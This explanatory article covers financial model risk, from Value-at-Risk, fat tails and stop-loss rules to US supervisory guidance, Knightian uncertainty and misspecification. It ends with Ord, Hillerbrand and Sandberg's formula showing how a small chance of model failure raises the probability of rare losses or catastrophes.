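# Model risk and unmodelled uncertainty: why statistical models misjudge rare losses, and when stop-loss rules are justified

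## Loss models, Value-at-Risk and stop-loss rules: the background

A risk model is a statistical model that estimates how much a portfolio may gain or lose over a coming period and assigns a probability to each outcome. Banks and investment funds use such models to decide how large a position to take and how much capital to hold against it. Under a stop-loss rule, which is cruder, an investor decides in advance to sell some or all of a position once it has lost a set amount. A risk model may give a ruinous day a probability of one in several million, and an investor who doubts that figure may want a stop-loss rule because the rule does not depend on it.

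### From past returns to future losses

A return is the percentage change in value over some period, often a day. Almost all risk models start from a record of past returns and assume that future returns will be similar. *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data* (Hendricks, 1996) compared the methods then in common use, which rest on two basic ideas.

One method is to assume a shape for the distribution of returns. The modeller takes the portfolio's changes in value over the last k days and computes their standard deviation, σ = √(Σ(x − μ)² / (k − 1)), where x is the change on each day and μ is the average change. This is sigma, the model's estimate of one standard deviation of returns over the stated period. The modeller then assumes that returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the size of one day's move has no bearing on the next. Under these assumptions,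 every percentile of loss is a known multiple of sigma, and the sigma for a longer period is the daily sigma times the square root of the number of days.

The other method, historical simulation, doesn't assume that losses follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. The modeller works out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each day in the record, sorts the results and finds the loss at the chosen level. With 500 days of data, the loss at the 99% level is the sixth largest, because the five larger ones make up the 1% of days that should be worse. The simple version can never produce a loss bigger than the worst one on the list.

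Either way, someone must choose how much of the past to use. Hendricks found that estimates from the last 50 days swung rapidly, while estimates from 1,250 days (about five years) were much steadier and so slower to reflect changes in the market. As a compromise, some methods give recent days more weight. Hendricks tested twelve variants on 1,000 randomly chosen currency portfolios from 1983 to 1994, and none was best on all nine of the study's criteria.

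The average change μ is an estimate of drift, the expected return of an asset or strategy per unit of time. Hendricks set it to zero throughout, which makes little difference to a one-day forecast. An asset with a drift of 7.5% a year earns about 0.03% on an average trading day, compared with a daily sigma of 1%. Over a year of 250 trading days, the drift adds up to 7.5%, while sigma grows only to about 16%. Drift therefore matters much more when deciding whether to stay invested for the next year than when measuring tomorrow's risk.

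### Value-at-Risk

The tail of a distribution covers rare, extreme outcomes. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio has only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a stated period, if the model is right. It marks where the tail of losses begins.

If a $100 million portfolio has a daily sigma of 1%, or $1 million, and its returns follow a normal distribution, it loses more than 2.33 sigma on 1% of days. Its 99% one-day VaR is therefore about $2.33 million. Losses can exceed this threshold, and under the normal distribution those that do average about $2.67 million, only slightly more than the VaR. With a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a normal distribution with the same sigma, the average could be far worse.

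The normal distribution thins very fast further out. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how long an investor should expect to wait for a loss of each size, assuming 250 trading days a year. Applied to the $100 million portfolio, their figures are as follows.

| One-day fall of at least | Loss | Probability on any one day | Expected about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
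| 2 sigma | $2 million | 2.3% | 44 trading days |
| 3 sigma | $3 million | 0.135% | 3 years |
| 4 sigma | $4 million | 0.0032% | 126 years |
| 5 sigma | $5 million | 0.000029% | 13,932 years |
| 6 sigma | $6 million | 0.0000001% | 4 million years |

A fall of five sigma or more thus has a probability of about 2.9 in 10 million. With 252 trading days a year, the other common convention, such a fall would occur on average once in about 13,800 years. The average wait grows 17-fold from two sigma to three and 290-fold from five to six.

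Dowd and colleagues were referring to a remark by David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, who in August 2007 explained heavy losses at one of the bank's hedge funds by "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such day is expected only about once in 10^135 years. The losses probably seemed so unlikely because the normal distribution was the wrong model, or because the estimate of its standard deviation was too low.

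VaR works better for ordinary losses. The 2025 edition of JPMorgan Chase's *Management's discussion and analysis* describes a historical simulation that uses the previous 12 months of data to estimate one-day VaR at roughly the 95% level. The bank's VaR averaged $40 million over the year and peaked at $136 million. At that level, losses should exceed VaR on 5% of days, or about 13 of the 259 days the bank checked, and it counted 12. This is a good result for ordinary bad days, but a dozen of them provide almost no information about a loss that should happen once in thousands of years.

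The bank calls VaR "inherently limited", above all when markets become illiquid or shift suddenly. Some risks have no usable price history, so the bank leaves them out of VaR or uses a stand-in price series. Average VaR fell from $47 million in 2024 to $40 million in 2025, which the bank says was mainly because it had less exposure to Visa shares and because turbulent days for currencies and bonds dropped out of the 12-month window. Losing those days from the window lowers VaR even when the holdings stay the same.

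### Leverage and drawdown

Whether an investor can survive a given loss depends on how much of the portfolio was bought with borrowed money. Leverage is the ratio of an investor's positions to the investor's own capital. Someone who owns the $100 million portfolio without borrowing loses 5% of their capital in a five-sigma fall. Someone who put in $20 million and borrowed $80 million has a leverage of five and loses a quarter of their capital in the same fall. A 20% fall would wipe out the second investor's capital.

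VaR also covers one fixed period at a time, but losses can build up over many periods. Drawdown, the fall in value from the highest point reached so far, measures this build-up. If the portfolio climbs from $100 million to $110 million and then falls to $99 million, it is 1% below its starting value but has a drawdown of 10%. Ten consecutive daily losses of 1% would also produce a drawdown of nearly 10%, though no single day's loss would come near the 99% VaR.

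The probability of a loss depends on the period over which it is measured. A $5 million loss in one day is the five-sigma event in the table. Over 25 trading days, sigma is itself 5%, so with no drift the same model gives about a one-in-six chance of ending the period down $5 million or more. A stop at a 5% loss would therefore usually be triggered by an ordinary bad month, even though it might look like protection against a once-in-13,800-years event.

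### Model risk

Bank supervisors use the term "model risk" for the danger that figures like these mislead the people who act on them. In the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), a letter of 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies define it as the "potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models", which may come from decisions based on a model's output. The letter replaced the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011), which had tied model risk to decisions based on "incorrect or misused" outputs and had included damage to a bank's reputation among the possible harms. The new definition covers only financial harm and does not require the output to be wrong or misused.

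The agencies also narrowed the definition of "model" to complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories. It now excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rule-based processes with no such theory behind them. A VaR system is clearly a model, while a simple instruction to sell after a 5% loss probably is not.

In 2011 the supervisors named two causes of model risk: errors in the model, and the wrong use of a model that may be sound. The new letter, SR 26-2, retains the second cause. A bank can misuse a model by deliberately applying it to a new product or market, or by failing to notice that market conditions or customers have changed while the model has not. The longer version of the 2011 text, which the US deposit insurer adopted as the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), describes both kinds of misuse. SR 26-2 adds a way to gauge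 model risk. A model with many assumptions and poor data carries more inherent risk, and that risk matters more when the bank uses the model for a large portfolio or an important purpose. Models that share data or assumptions can also go wrong together, so the agencies advise banks to assess their total model risk as well as the risk of each model.

The usual defence against model risk is validation, which means checking a model's design, comparing its output with what then happened, and watching its performance over time. JPMorgan Chase's count of 12 bad days is an example of comparing output with what happened. The agencies write that "material model risk can remain" even after sound modelling and rigorous validation, and the 2011 guidance already held that model risk "cannot be eliminated". The agencies advise banks to know a model's limitations, keep monitoring it, and supplement its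 output with other information. SR 26-2 is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone.

A trading desk can supplement a loss model with a limit on losses that have already happened. It can apply this limit without any particular belief about how likely or how large rare losses are.

### Kinds of stop-loss rule

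Kaminski and Lo (2013), in *When do stop-loss rules stop losses?*, define stop-loss rules as policies, fixed in advance, that reduce a portfolio's exposure once its cumulative losses reach a threshold. A trader who sells in alarm on the day is therefore not following a stop-loss rule. The definition does not specify the threshold, how much to sell or whose losses count, and the rules in use differ on all three.

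The simplest stop-loss rule has a fixed level, which limits the loss since purchase. An investor who buys a share at $20 and sets the stop at $19 sells if the price falls to $19, even if it has reached $24 in the meantime. Under a trailing rule, the level rises with the price and never comes down, which limits the drawdown. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* on stop orders gives an example. An investor buys at $20, waits until the share reaches $22 and then sets a trailing stop $1 below the market price. The share peaks at $24, which raises the stop to $23, and the investor sells when the price drops back to that level, making a profit of about $3 a share.

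A complete stop-loss rule specifies when to buy back as well as when to sell. *Using Trailing Stop-Loss Rules to Reduce Risk*, from the Auckland Centre for Financial Research (ACFR), studies a trailing rule that includes both. The initial selling trigger is a set percentage below the purchase price, and the investor buys back once the price has risen past a second level chosen beforehand.

A rule can also call for a partial cut. The hedge fund Millennium splits its capital among many portfolio managers. According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by eFinancialCareers, it halves the capital of a manager with $1 billion after a loss of $50 million (5%), and at $75 million (7.5%) the manager will probably lose the job as well. Unlike the other stops, this second threshold removes the trader rather than closing a position. The eFinancialCareers article *Hedge fund Millennium spells out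 why zombie portfolio managers exist* reports that Citadel has no strict stop-loss policy and that Balyasny professes to handle losses more through conversation.

Banks have long set limits for a trader or business unit as a whole. The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, part of a 1998 manual for bank examiners, lists "stop-loss" limits on cumulative losses over a day, a week or a month alongside limits on VaR. When a desk reaches a stop-loss limit, senior managers must hedge or liquidate the position. Some banks leave more room for judgement. At JPMorgan Chase, which uses drawdowns in trading revenue as one of its risk measures, a breach of a risk limit leads to a consultation, after which managers may reduce the position or temporarily raise the limit. A limit that managers can raise after a desk reaches it is weaker than a stop-loss rule.

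Research Affiliates, an asset manager, applies stops both to single instruments and to entire quantitative strategies. A loss on one instrument may reflect only news about that instrument, whereas a loss across a whole strategy could mean that the reasoning behind the strategy was wrong or no longer holds.

### The rule and the order

A stop-loss rule determines when to sell, but the sale still has to be carried out. Many investors do this by placing a stop order with a broker. Once the share reaches the stop price, the order becomes a market order, which sells at whatever price is available. The SEC stresses that the stop price is only a trigger, and that in a fast market the investor may receive a very different price. A stop-limit order limits this risk by adding a lowest acceptable price. With a trigger at $3.00 and a limit at $2.50, for example, the investor will never sell below $2.50,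 but may not sell at all.

The difference shows up in a gap, which is a jump in price past the stop level with no trading in between. Suppose the owner of the $100 million portfolio has a rule to sell everything after a 5% loss, and the market opens one morning 12% lower. A stop order sells at about $88 million, for a loss of $12 million. A stop-limit order with a floor at $94 million sells nothing, and the owner still holds the whole position in a falling market. The owner followed the same rule in both cases, but neither order kept the loss to $5 million.

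The owner still has to decide how far to trust a probability such as 2.9 in 10 million, when no record of market prices is long enough to check it. The owner also has to decide whether a loss of a set size should trigger a cut, since selling may raise or lower returns depending on how prices behave afterwards.

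## Uncertainty inside a model and uncertainty about the model

Under a normal distribution, a five-sigma fall has a probability of 2.9 in 10 million. An investor who distrusts that figure may doubt the estimate of sigma, the choice of a normal distribution, or the use of any distribution fitted to past returns. More data can reduce the doubt about sigma and may help with the choice of distribution, but it may do nothing to reduce the doubt about relying on past returns.

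### Four layers of uncertainty

*Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) divides uncertainty into risk, model ambiguity and model misspecification. In its example, a decision maker consults several experts. Each expert's probability describes risk, not knowing which expert to believe is ambiguity, and the possibility that all of them are wrong is misspecification. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) also counts doubt about a model's parameters as ambiguity. Treating that doubt as a separate layer gives four layers.

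The first is chance within a known distribution. Suppose the owner of the $100 million portfolio knew that daily returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a sigma of 1%. The owner still wouldn't know tomorrow's return. There would be a 16% chance of losing more than $1 million, and more data couldn't change that probability.

In practice the owner has to estimate sigma, which adds parameter uncertainty. If 50 days of returns give an estimate of 1%, the 95% confidence interval for the true sigma runs from 0.84% to 1.24%. That puts the 99% VaR between about $1.9 million and $2.9 million. With 1,250 days, the range narrows to between $2.24 million and $2.42 million. Both ranges assume normal returns and a constant sigma, so using a longer record makes the estimate more precise but doesn't test either assumption.

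An investor may also have several models and not know which to use. Kato and Yoshiba (2000), in *Model Risk and Its Control*, priced options to buy dollars for yen with two models. The standard Black–Scholes model holds interest rates constant, while the Amin–Jarrow model lets them vary. For a five-year option to buy at 105.71 yen, the exchange rate that day, the prices were 5.49 and 5.48 yen per dollar. For an option to buy at 158.57 yen, they were 0.95 and 0.87, a difference of roughly a tenth.

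The Amin–Jarrow price also depends on the correlation between the exchange rate and dollar interest rates. Kato and Yoshiba put this correlation at 0.05, based on about a year of data. If it were 1, the price of the first option would be more than 20% lower. The correlation is an uncertain parameter in the Amin–Jarrow model, but the Black–Scholes model omits it, so the Black–Scholes price would stay the same.

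Finally, every model on the list may be inadequate. Kato and Yoshiba warn that few people trade such long options, and that there may be nobody willing to deal at the price a model gives. Choosing between the two models, or averaging them, does not help a holder who cannot find a buyer. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this misspecification, meaning that the correct model may lie outside the set the decision maker has listed.

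### Kay's bus stop

The economist John Kay, in *Amaranth and the limits of mathematical modelling*, an essay prompted by a hedge fund's collapse, reduces the layers to two. The first is risk within the model, which standard distributions and historical data can describe and which VaR deals with. The second is uncertainty about whether the model describes the world accurately, either in the past that supplied its data or in the future where people will use it. Kay argues that anyone who attaches a probability to a forecast has used a model, knowingly or not, and that the probability leaves out the chance that the model fails. Such forecasts are therefore too confident, and nobody has much idea by how much.

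Kay gives the example of waiting for a bus. If buses run exactly every ten minutes and a passenger arrives at a random moment, the chance of a bus in the first minute is one in ten. After nine minutes without a bus, one is certain to come in the tenth. But people at bus stops become more confident at first that a bus is about to arrive, then less confident as they begin to suspect that something has gone wrong.

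A small doubt is enough to produce this rise and fall. Suppose there is a 5% chance that no bus is running, and that otherwise one arrives at a uniformly random time within ten minutes. If none has come after t minutes, either no bus is running (0.05) or one is running and has yet to arrive (0.95 × (1 − t/10)). Bayes' rule, which reweights hypotheses according to how probable each made the evidence, then gives:

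P(no bus running | none after t minutes) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − t/10))

Up to the ninth minute, the chance of a bus in the next minute is 0.095 divided by the same denominator. After that, the chance falls because less than a full minute of the timetable remains.

| Minutes waited | Bus in next minute, if one is certainly running | Bus in next minute, with the 5% doubt | No bus running |
|---|---|---|---|
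| 0 | 10% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 18% | 9.5% |
| 9 | 100% | 66% | 34% |
| 9.5 | 100% | 49% | 51% |
| 10 | no answer | 0% | 100% |

At the start, the doubt changes the chance of a bus by only half a percentage point. After nine minutes, it lowers the chance from certainty to about two in three. At ten minutes, the model without the doubt can't give a chance, because it assigned zero probability to a wait that long.

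The doubt grows faster when the model gives a lower probability to what is happening. Kay writes that a model with irregular buses would still make a bus more imminent the longer the passenger has waited. That is true of buses that run early or late against a timetable, but not of buses that arrive completely at random, on average once every ten minutes. If such buses are running, the chance that one comes in the next minute is 9.5%, however long the passenger has waited. A passenger who starts with the same 5% doubt would have to wait about half an hour before a cancellation became the more likely explanation, compared with nine and a half minutes in the table. Similarly, fat-tailed models of losses give very bad days a higher probability than a normal distribution does, so a very bad day is weaker evidence against them.

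### Knight's uncertainty and Derman's list

Kay's distinction resembles an older one by the economist Frank Knight, but the two draw the line in different places. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, classifies probabilities by how people arrive at them. For a perfect die, calculation is enough. The chance that a building will burn down has to come from records of similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method and has to rely on judgement, because too few similar cases exist. Knight calls the first two cases, which are measurable, "risk" and the third "uncertainty".

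By this test, a VaR figure describes a risk, since it rests on a record of many similar days. But Knight also recognised that statistics give only "a probability as to what the true probability is", which is parameter uncertainty, and that it takes judgement as well as statistics to be confident that past proportions will hold in the future. Kay counts doubt about that judgement as uncertainty about the model, so a VaR figure can describe a risk in Knight's sense and still fail because the future differs from the record.

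Knight also mentions events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. Townsend et al. (2024) read Knight's true uncertainty as uncertainty about what is possible, rather than how probable it is. On that reading, true uncertainty comes close to misspecification, where the list of models is itself in doubt.

Emanuel Derman, who worked on pricing models at Goldman Sachs, distinguishes seven types of model risk in *Model Risk* (1996). Kato and Yoshiba reproduce his list. The examples below apply the seven types to a portfolio like the one above.

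| Derman's type | Example |
|---|---|
| Inapplicability of modelling | A share's value depends on a single court ruling with no precedent |
| Incorrect model | The model uses a normal distribution for returns that have a fat tail |
| Correct model, incorrect solution | An analyst makes an algebra mistake when deriving the VaR formula |
| Correct model, inappropriate use | A bank applies a model of large companies' shares to rarely traded ones |
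| Badly approximated solution | A simulation uses too few random trials |
| Software and hardware bugs | The program counts a bet on falling prices as a bet on rising ones |
| Unstable data | Sigma comes from a calm year and the next year is turbulent |

Even a model that describes the market perfectly can have an incorrect solution, a bad approximation or a bug, but a second team can find these by redoing the calculation. An incorrect model is harder to catch this way, because a second team with the same assumptions will get the same answer. Inappropriate use can also be hard to notice from the output alone. In the lecture notes *Model Risk*, Haugh (2016) warns against fitting a model to the prices of one class of securities and then using it to price a very different class. Derman's first type, in which the subject doesn't suit modelling, is the most radical because adding more models to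 the list will not help.

Whether a model is adequate also depends on what it is for. Rebonato's *Theory and Practice of Model Risk Management* defines model risk, for instruments that rarely trade, as the risk that the model's value differs significantly from the price at which the instrument later trades. A more realistic model doesn't necessarily reduce this risk, because that price depends on what other traders will pay. Rebonato mentions anecdotal evidence that traders returned to cruder models for some interest-rate options after the Russian crisis. Kato and Yoshiba, drawing on media reports, describe an institution that had built up a large position in an unusual type of swap. It lost several billion yen when it adopted the model that the rest of the market had already moved to.

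### Deciding when every listed model may be wrong

In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2023) distinguish ambiguity from misspecification in statistical terms. Each model assigns probabilities to outcomes (a likelihood), and the decision maker assigns weights to the models (a prior). Ambiguity is doubt about the weights, while misspecification is doubt about the probabilities the models assign.

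Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive a rule for a decision maker who has both doubts. Let Q be the set of listed models, and let p be any probability distribution at all, listed or not. In its most tractable version, the rule gives an action f the value

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }

Here E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of the action if p is true, and R(p‖q) is relative entropy, which measures how far p is from a listed model q. The decision maker looks for the distribution that makes the action look worst, but distributions far from every listed model carry a penalty. A low λ makes this penalty small, which represents a decision maker who strongly fears misspecification. If λ is infinite, the decision maker considers only the listed models and assumes the worst of them.

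Suppose the portfolio's owner cares only about expected money and lists a single model, a normal distribution with an average gain of $30,000 a day and a sigma of $1 million. The formula then reduces to μ − σ²/(2λ), where μ is the average gain and amounts are in millions of dollars. A day's exposure is worth the full $30,000 if λ is infinite and nothing if λ is 16.7. Below that, the owner would rather not hold the portfolio. The distribution that cancels the gain at λ = 16.7 is an ordinary normal distribution with the same sigma and an average loss of $30,000 a day. Over a year, the two distributions differ by 15% in expected return, which is slightly less than one annual sigma, so even with a year of returns, the owner could easily fail to tell them apart.

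The rule still depends on which models are listed, because relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an event that every listed model rules out. If the bus arrives within ten minutes or not at all in every listed model, the passenger will ignore the possibility of a bus in the eleventh minute, whatever the value of λ. The data also don't determine λ, which measures how much the decision maker fears that the listed models are wrong.

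Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, note that anyone who knew exactly what was wrong with a model would presumably fix it, but someone who allows for too many possible faults may have little useful to say about the decision. The rule also ties fear of misspecification to pessimism about which listed model is right. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses a more general version that separates the two attitudes.

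### Can one larger distribution contain all the doubt?

A Bayesian, who represents every uncertainty as a probability, would question the need for these layers. The owner can put weights on different values of sigma and on different models, then average the results into a single distribution with one probability for each loss. For the owner with 50 days of data, averaging over the possible values of sigma with a standard neutral prior raises the 99% VaR from $2.33 million to $2.40 million. Knight concedes much of this, writing that in a single isolated case it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Over many decisions, errors of judgement also tend to cancel out to some extent. But Knight makes an exception for a decision that puts a person's whole fortune at stake, since no later decision can make up for the loss.

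In experiments, people treat the layers differently. Aydogan and colleagues offered 125 students bets that paid €20 or nothing, depending on the colour of a card drawn from a deck. Some decks had one of two listed mixes of black and red cards, with a 50% chance of each. For others, the students knew the two possible mixes but not their probabilities (ambiguity). In a third set, the deck probably had one of the listed mixes but might have had an unlisted one (misspecification). Nothing favoured black over red in any deck, so a Bayesian would value all the bets equally. On average, the students were willing to give up 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and another 5.3% to avoid misspecification. Risk professionals also treated the layers differently.

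A Bayesian can call this a mistake. The misspecification was also mild compared with that in a market, which can fail in ways that nobody has described. The students knew that even an unlisted deck held only black and red cards, and that there was at least a 50% chance that the deck had one of the listed mixes.

A problem with the Bayesian argument is that averaging requires a complete list of possibilities. Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the approach its best-known axioms, recognised this. In principle, a decision maker should consider every state the world might be in and choose one plan for all of them. Savage thought nobody could do this even when planning a picnic. People instead analyse a "small world" that leaves out most distinctions and hope their conclusions would hold in a larger one, but the axioms provide no way to check whether the small world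 is large enough.

The passenger who allows for a cancellation has a model with only two possibilities, a bus within ten minutes or no bus at all. If no bus has come after ten minutes, the model gives a 100% probability that none is running. If a bus then arrives a minute later, this larger model has failed just as the smaller one did, because it gave that outcome no probability.

Adding "something else" to the list, which philosophers of science call the catch-all hypothesis, makes the list complete but doesn't make Bayes' rule usable. The rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "something else" is too vague to provide one. The same initial doubt and the same evidence can lead to different advice, depending on what the doubt is about. Suppose the passenger's 5% doubt is about a diversion, which would make the bus arrive at a random time within twenty minutes.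 After nine minutes without a bus, the doubt would have grown to 22%, not 34%. After ten, the chance of a bus in the next minute would be 10% instead of zero, and the passenger might do well to stay.

The Bayesian is right that any doubt someone can state precisely, such as an uncertain sigma, a rival model or a cancelled bus, can go into the larger distribution and become uncertainty inside the model. People can move more of their doubts into a model as they improve it, but some uncertainty about the model always remains, because the improved model may also be wrong. The EA Forum's reference entry *Model uncertainty* recommends weighting the predictions of several models but accepts that all of them may be inappropriate. It cites Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who argue that a rare disaster may be much more probable if the model is wrong.

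### What a 5% chance of model failure can mean

Kay calls uncertainty about the model "unquantifiable", yet the bus example gave it a probability of 5%. The chance that a model is wrong in some respect is closer to 100%. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote the statistician George Box, who wrote that all models are wrong and that scientists shouldn't worry about "mice when there are tigers abroad". The 5% must therefore be the chance of model failure, meaning errors large enough to matter for a particular use of the model. A loss model might have a 5% chance of failing as a guide to ordinary bad days and a far higher chance of failing for five-sigma falls.

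Sometimes the number is a frequency. If the bus company's records show 25 cancellations in 500 days, 5% is an ordinary statistical estimate that a better model of the bus would include. Doubt about the model would then be doubt about whether the records still apply.

A bank could try to measure model failure in the same way. If 2 of its last 40 models had failed, the estimated failure rate would be 5%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.6% to 17%. The 40 models might also have little in common with the one in question. Knight accepts that people judge forecasters by their record in similar matters, but points out that anyone can create a class of similar cases by interpreting "similar" loosely enough.

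Without a usable class of past cases, the 5% expresses a degree of confidence. Knight observed that business people estimate how good their own estimates are and act on the result. The uncertainty they feel is then the product of two ratios. The passenger, for example, multiplies a 95% chance that a bus is running by a 10% chance that it comes in the first minute and gets 9.5%, but no record of past cases could show that the answer should have been 4%. Knight thought it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to treat such a number as the objective chance that a judgement is correct, even though it has the form of a probability.

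Kay is therefore right that nobody can measure such a doubt, but a passenger can still use a rough number to see when it matters. With an initial doubt of 1%, 5% or 20%, the chance of a bus in the first minute is much the same, at 9.9%, 9.5% or 8%. After nine minutes without a bus, the initial doubt matters far more, because the chance of a bus in the next minute is 91%, 66% or 29%. A passenger who wants to leave as soon as the bus is more likely to be cancelled than still coming would leave by nine minutes if the initial doubt was greater than one in eleven, or about 9%. Judging whether a doubt is above or below 9% is easier than defending a figure of exactly 5%.

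Besides the 5% chance that the model fails, we need the probability of the event if it does fail. For the bus this is zero, because a cancelled bus never comes, so the full chance of a bus in the first minute is 95% times 10%, or 9.5%. Large losses are still possible when a loss model fails, so the portfolio's owner also needs some idea of how probable they would then be.

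## How a small chance of model failure changes the odds of a rare loss

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for combining the chance that a model fails with the chance of a disaster if it does. They wrote about disasters that could kill billions of people, but the formula holds for any event.

### The mixture formula

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the event that the catastrophe occurs and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. The report's figure is P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, but its readers want to know P(X), which also accounts for the possibility that the argument is unsound.

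The catastrophe either happens with a sound argument or happens with an unsound one. Both can't be true at once, so the probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A) × P(A), and the same goes for not A. Therefore

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The overall probability of catastrophe is the average of its probability if the argument is sound and its probability if the argument is flawed, weighted by how likely each case is. In the example that Ord and colleagues use, the argument looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The sound case then contributes just under one in a billion to the total, and the flawed case contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's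 figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The formula also applies to reports that rule out a catastrophe. P(X|A) is then zero, but P(X) is still P(X|not A)P(not A). Nassim Nicholas Taleb similarly argues in *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up* that nobody can consistently *estimate* a probability to be zero, because every estimate has an error that puts a lower bound on the probability.

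The correction hardly matters for more ordinary risks. Adding 0.001 percentage points raises a 10% risk only to 10.001%, but it doubles a 0.001% risk. Ord and colleagues add that the correction is worth making only when the stakes are high. An additional one-in-a-million chance deserves attention if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

### Theory, model and calculation

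To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculation. A theory is general background, such as Newtonian mechanics or the efficient market hypothesis (roughly, that prices already reflect available information). A model applies the theory to a particular case, as the Black–Scholes model does for options, and the calculation gets a number out of the model. If T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C that the calculation is correct, then

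P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. The formula assumes that calculation mistakes are independent of the other two factors. If each of the three factors has a probability of 99%, the argument has about a 3% chance of failing. Ord and colleagues prefer this three-part division to the usual one between model and parameter uncertainty, which leaves out wrong theories and plain mistakes.

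Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, is an example of a failed model. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the energy from lithium-7, which supplied most of the yield. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of a failed theory. He calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which also heats the planet.

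Calculations fail more often than one might expect. Studies suggest that hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per simple calculation. They also cite a sample of *Nature* and *British Medical Journal* papers in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, and audits that found errors in roughly 88% of working spreadsheets. Some bugs appear only in extreme conditions. A search routine in Java's standard libraries ran for nine years before anyone noticed that it failed on very large lists.

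Retractions are the best evidence here of how often whole papers are flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, and many flawed papers are never retracted. These figures make a P(not A) below one in a thousand hard to defend without special reasons. However, they come mostly from medicine and office work, and many of the errors were probably too small to change a conclusion. They also don't measure P(X|not A).

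### Two particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied their method to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. Critics feared that collisions there might create a black hole or a clump of "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. The standard reply was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars.

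An influential analysis used this kind of evidence to put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC. If each of the analysis's about 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The cosmic-ray argument turned out to have a gap. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the gap did not mean that RHIC was dangerous.

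For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for such confidence and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

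The LHC has since run without causing a catastrophe, which was likely whether the risk was one in a billion or one in ten thousand. *Uncertain Risks* (Johnson, 2022) uses the collider as a legal case study and notes that experiments can't avoid this kind of uncertainty, since their purpose is to go beyond existing knowledge.

### The five-sigma day

For the $100 million portfolio, let X be a fall of five sigma or more tomorrow. Its probability is 2.9 in 10 million if the model is right. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind that figure, so nearly all the doubt concerns the theory and the model, and "not A" amounts to model failure. Suppose the owner puts the chance of model failure at 1%, and the chance of such a day under failure at one in a thousand. Then

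P(X) = 0.99 × 0.00000029 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000103

This is about 1 in 100,000, or 36 times the model's own figure. If the chance of the loss under failure is still one in a thousand, model failure accounts for more than half of the total once the owner's doubt exceeds about 1 in 3,500.

The average wait for a five-sigma fall is about 14,000 years if the model is right and four years if it has failed. The owner doesn't know which applies, but converting the combined probability into one fall about every 390 years would be misleading, because neither wait is close to that. After 1,000 trading days without a five-sigma fall, the owner should lower the probability that the model has failed from 1% to about 0.4%, assuming that any failure was there from the start.

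For a three-sigma fall the doubt barely matters. If its chance under failure is 1%, the total rises only from 0.135% to 0.144%.

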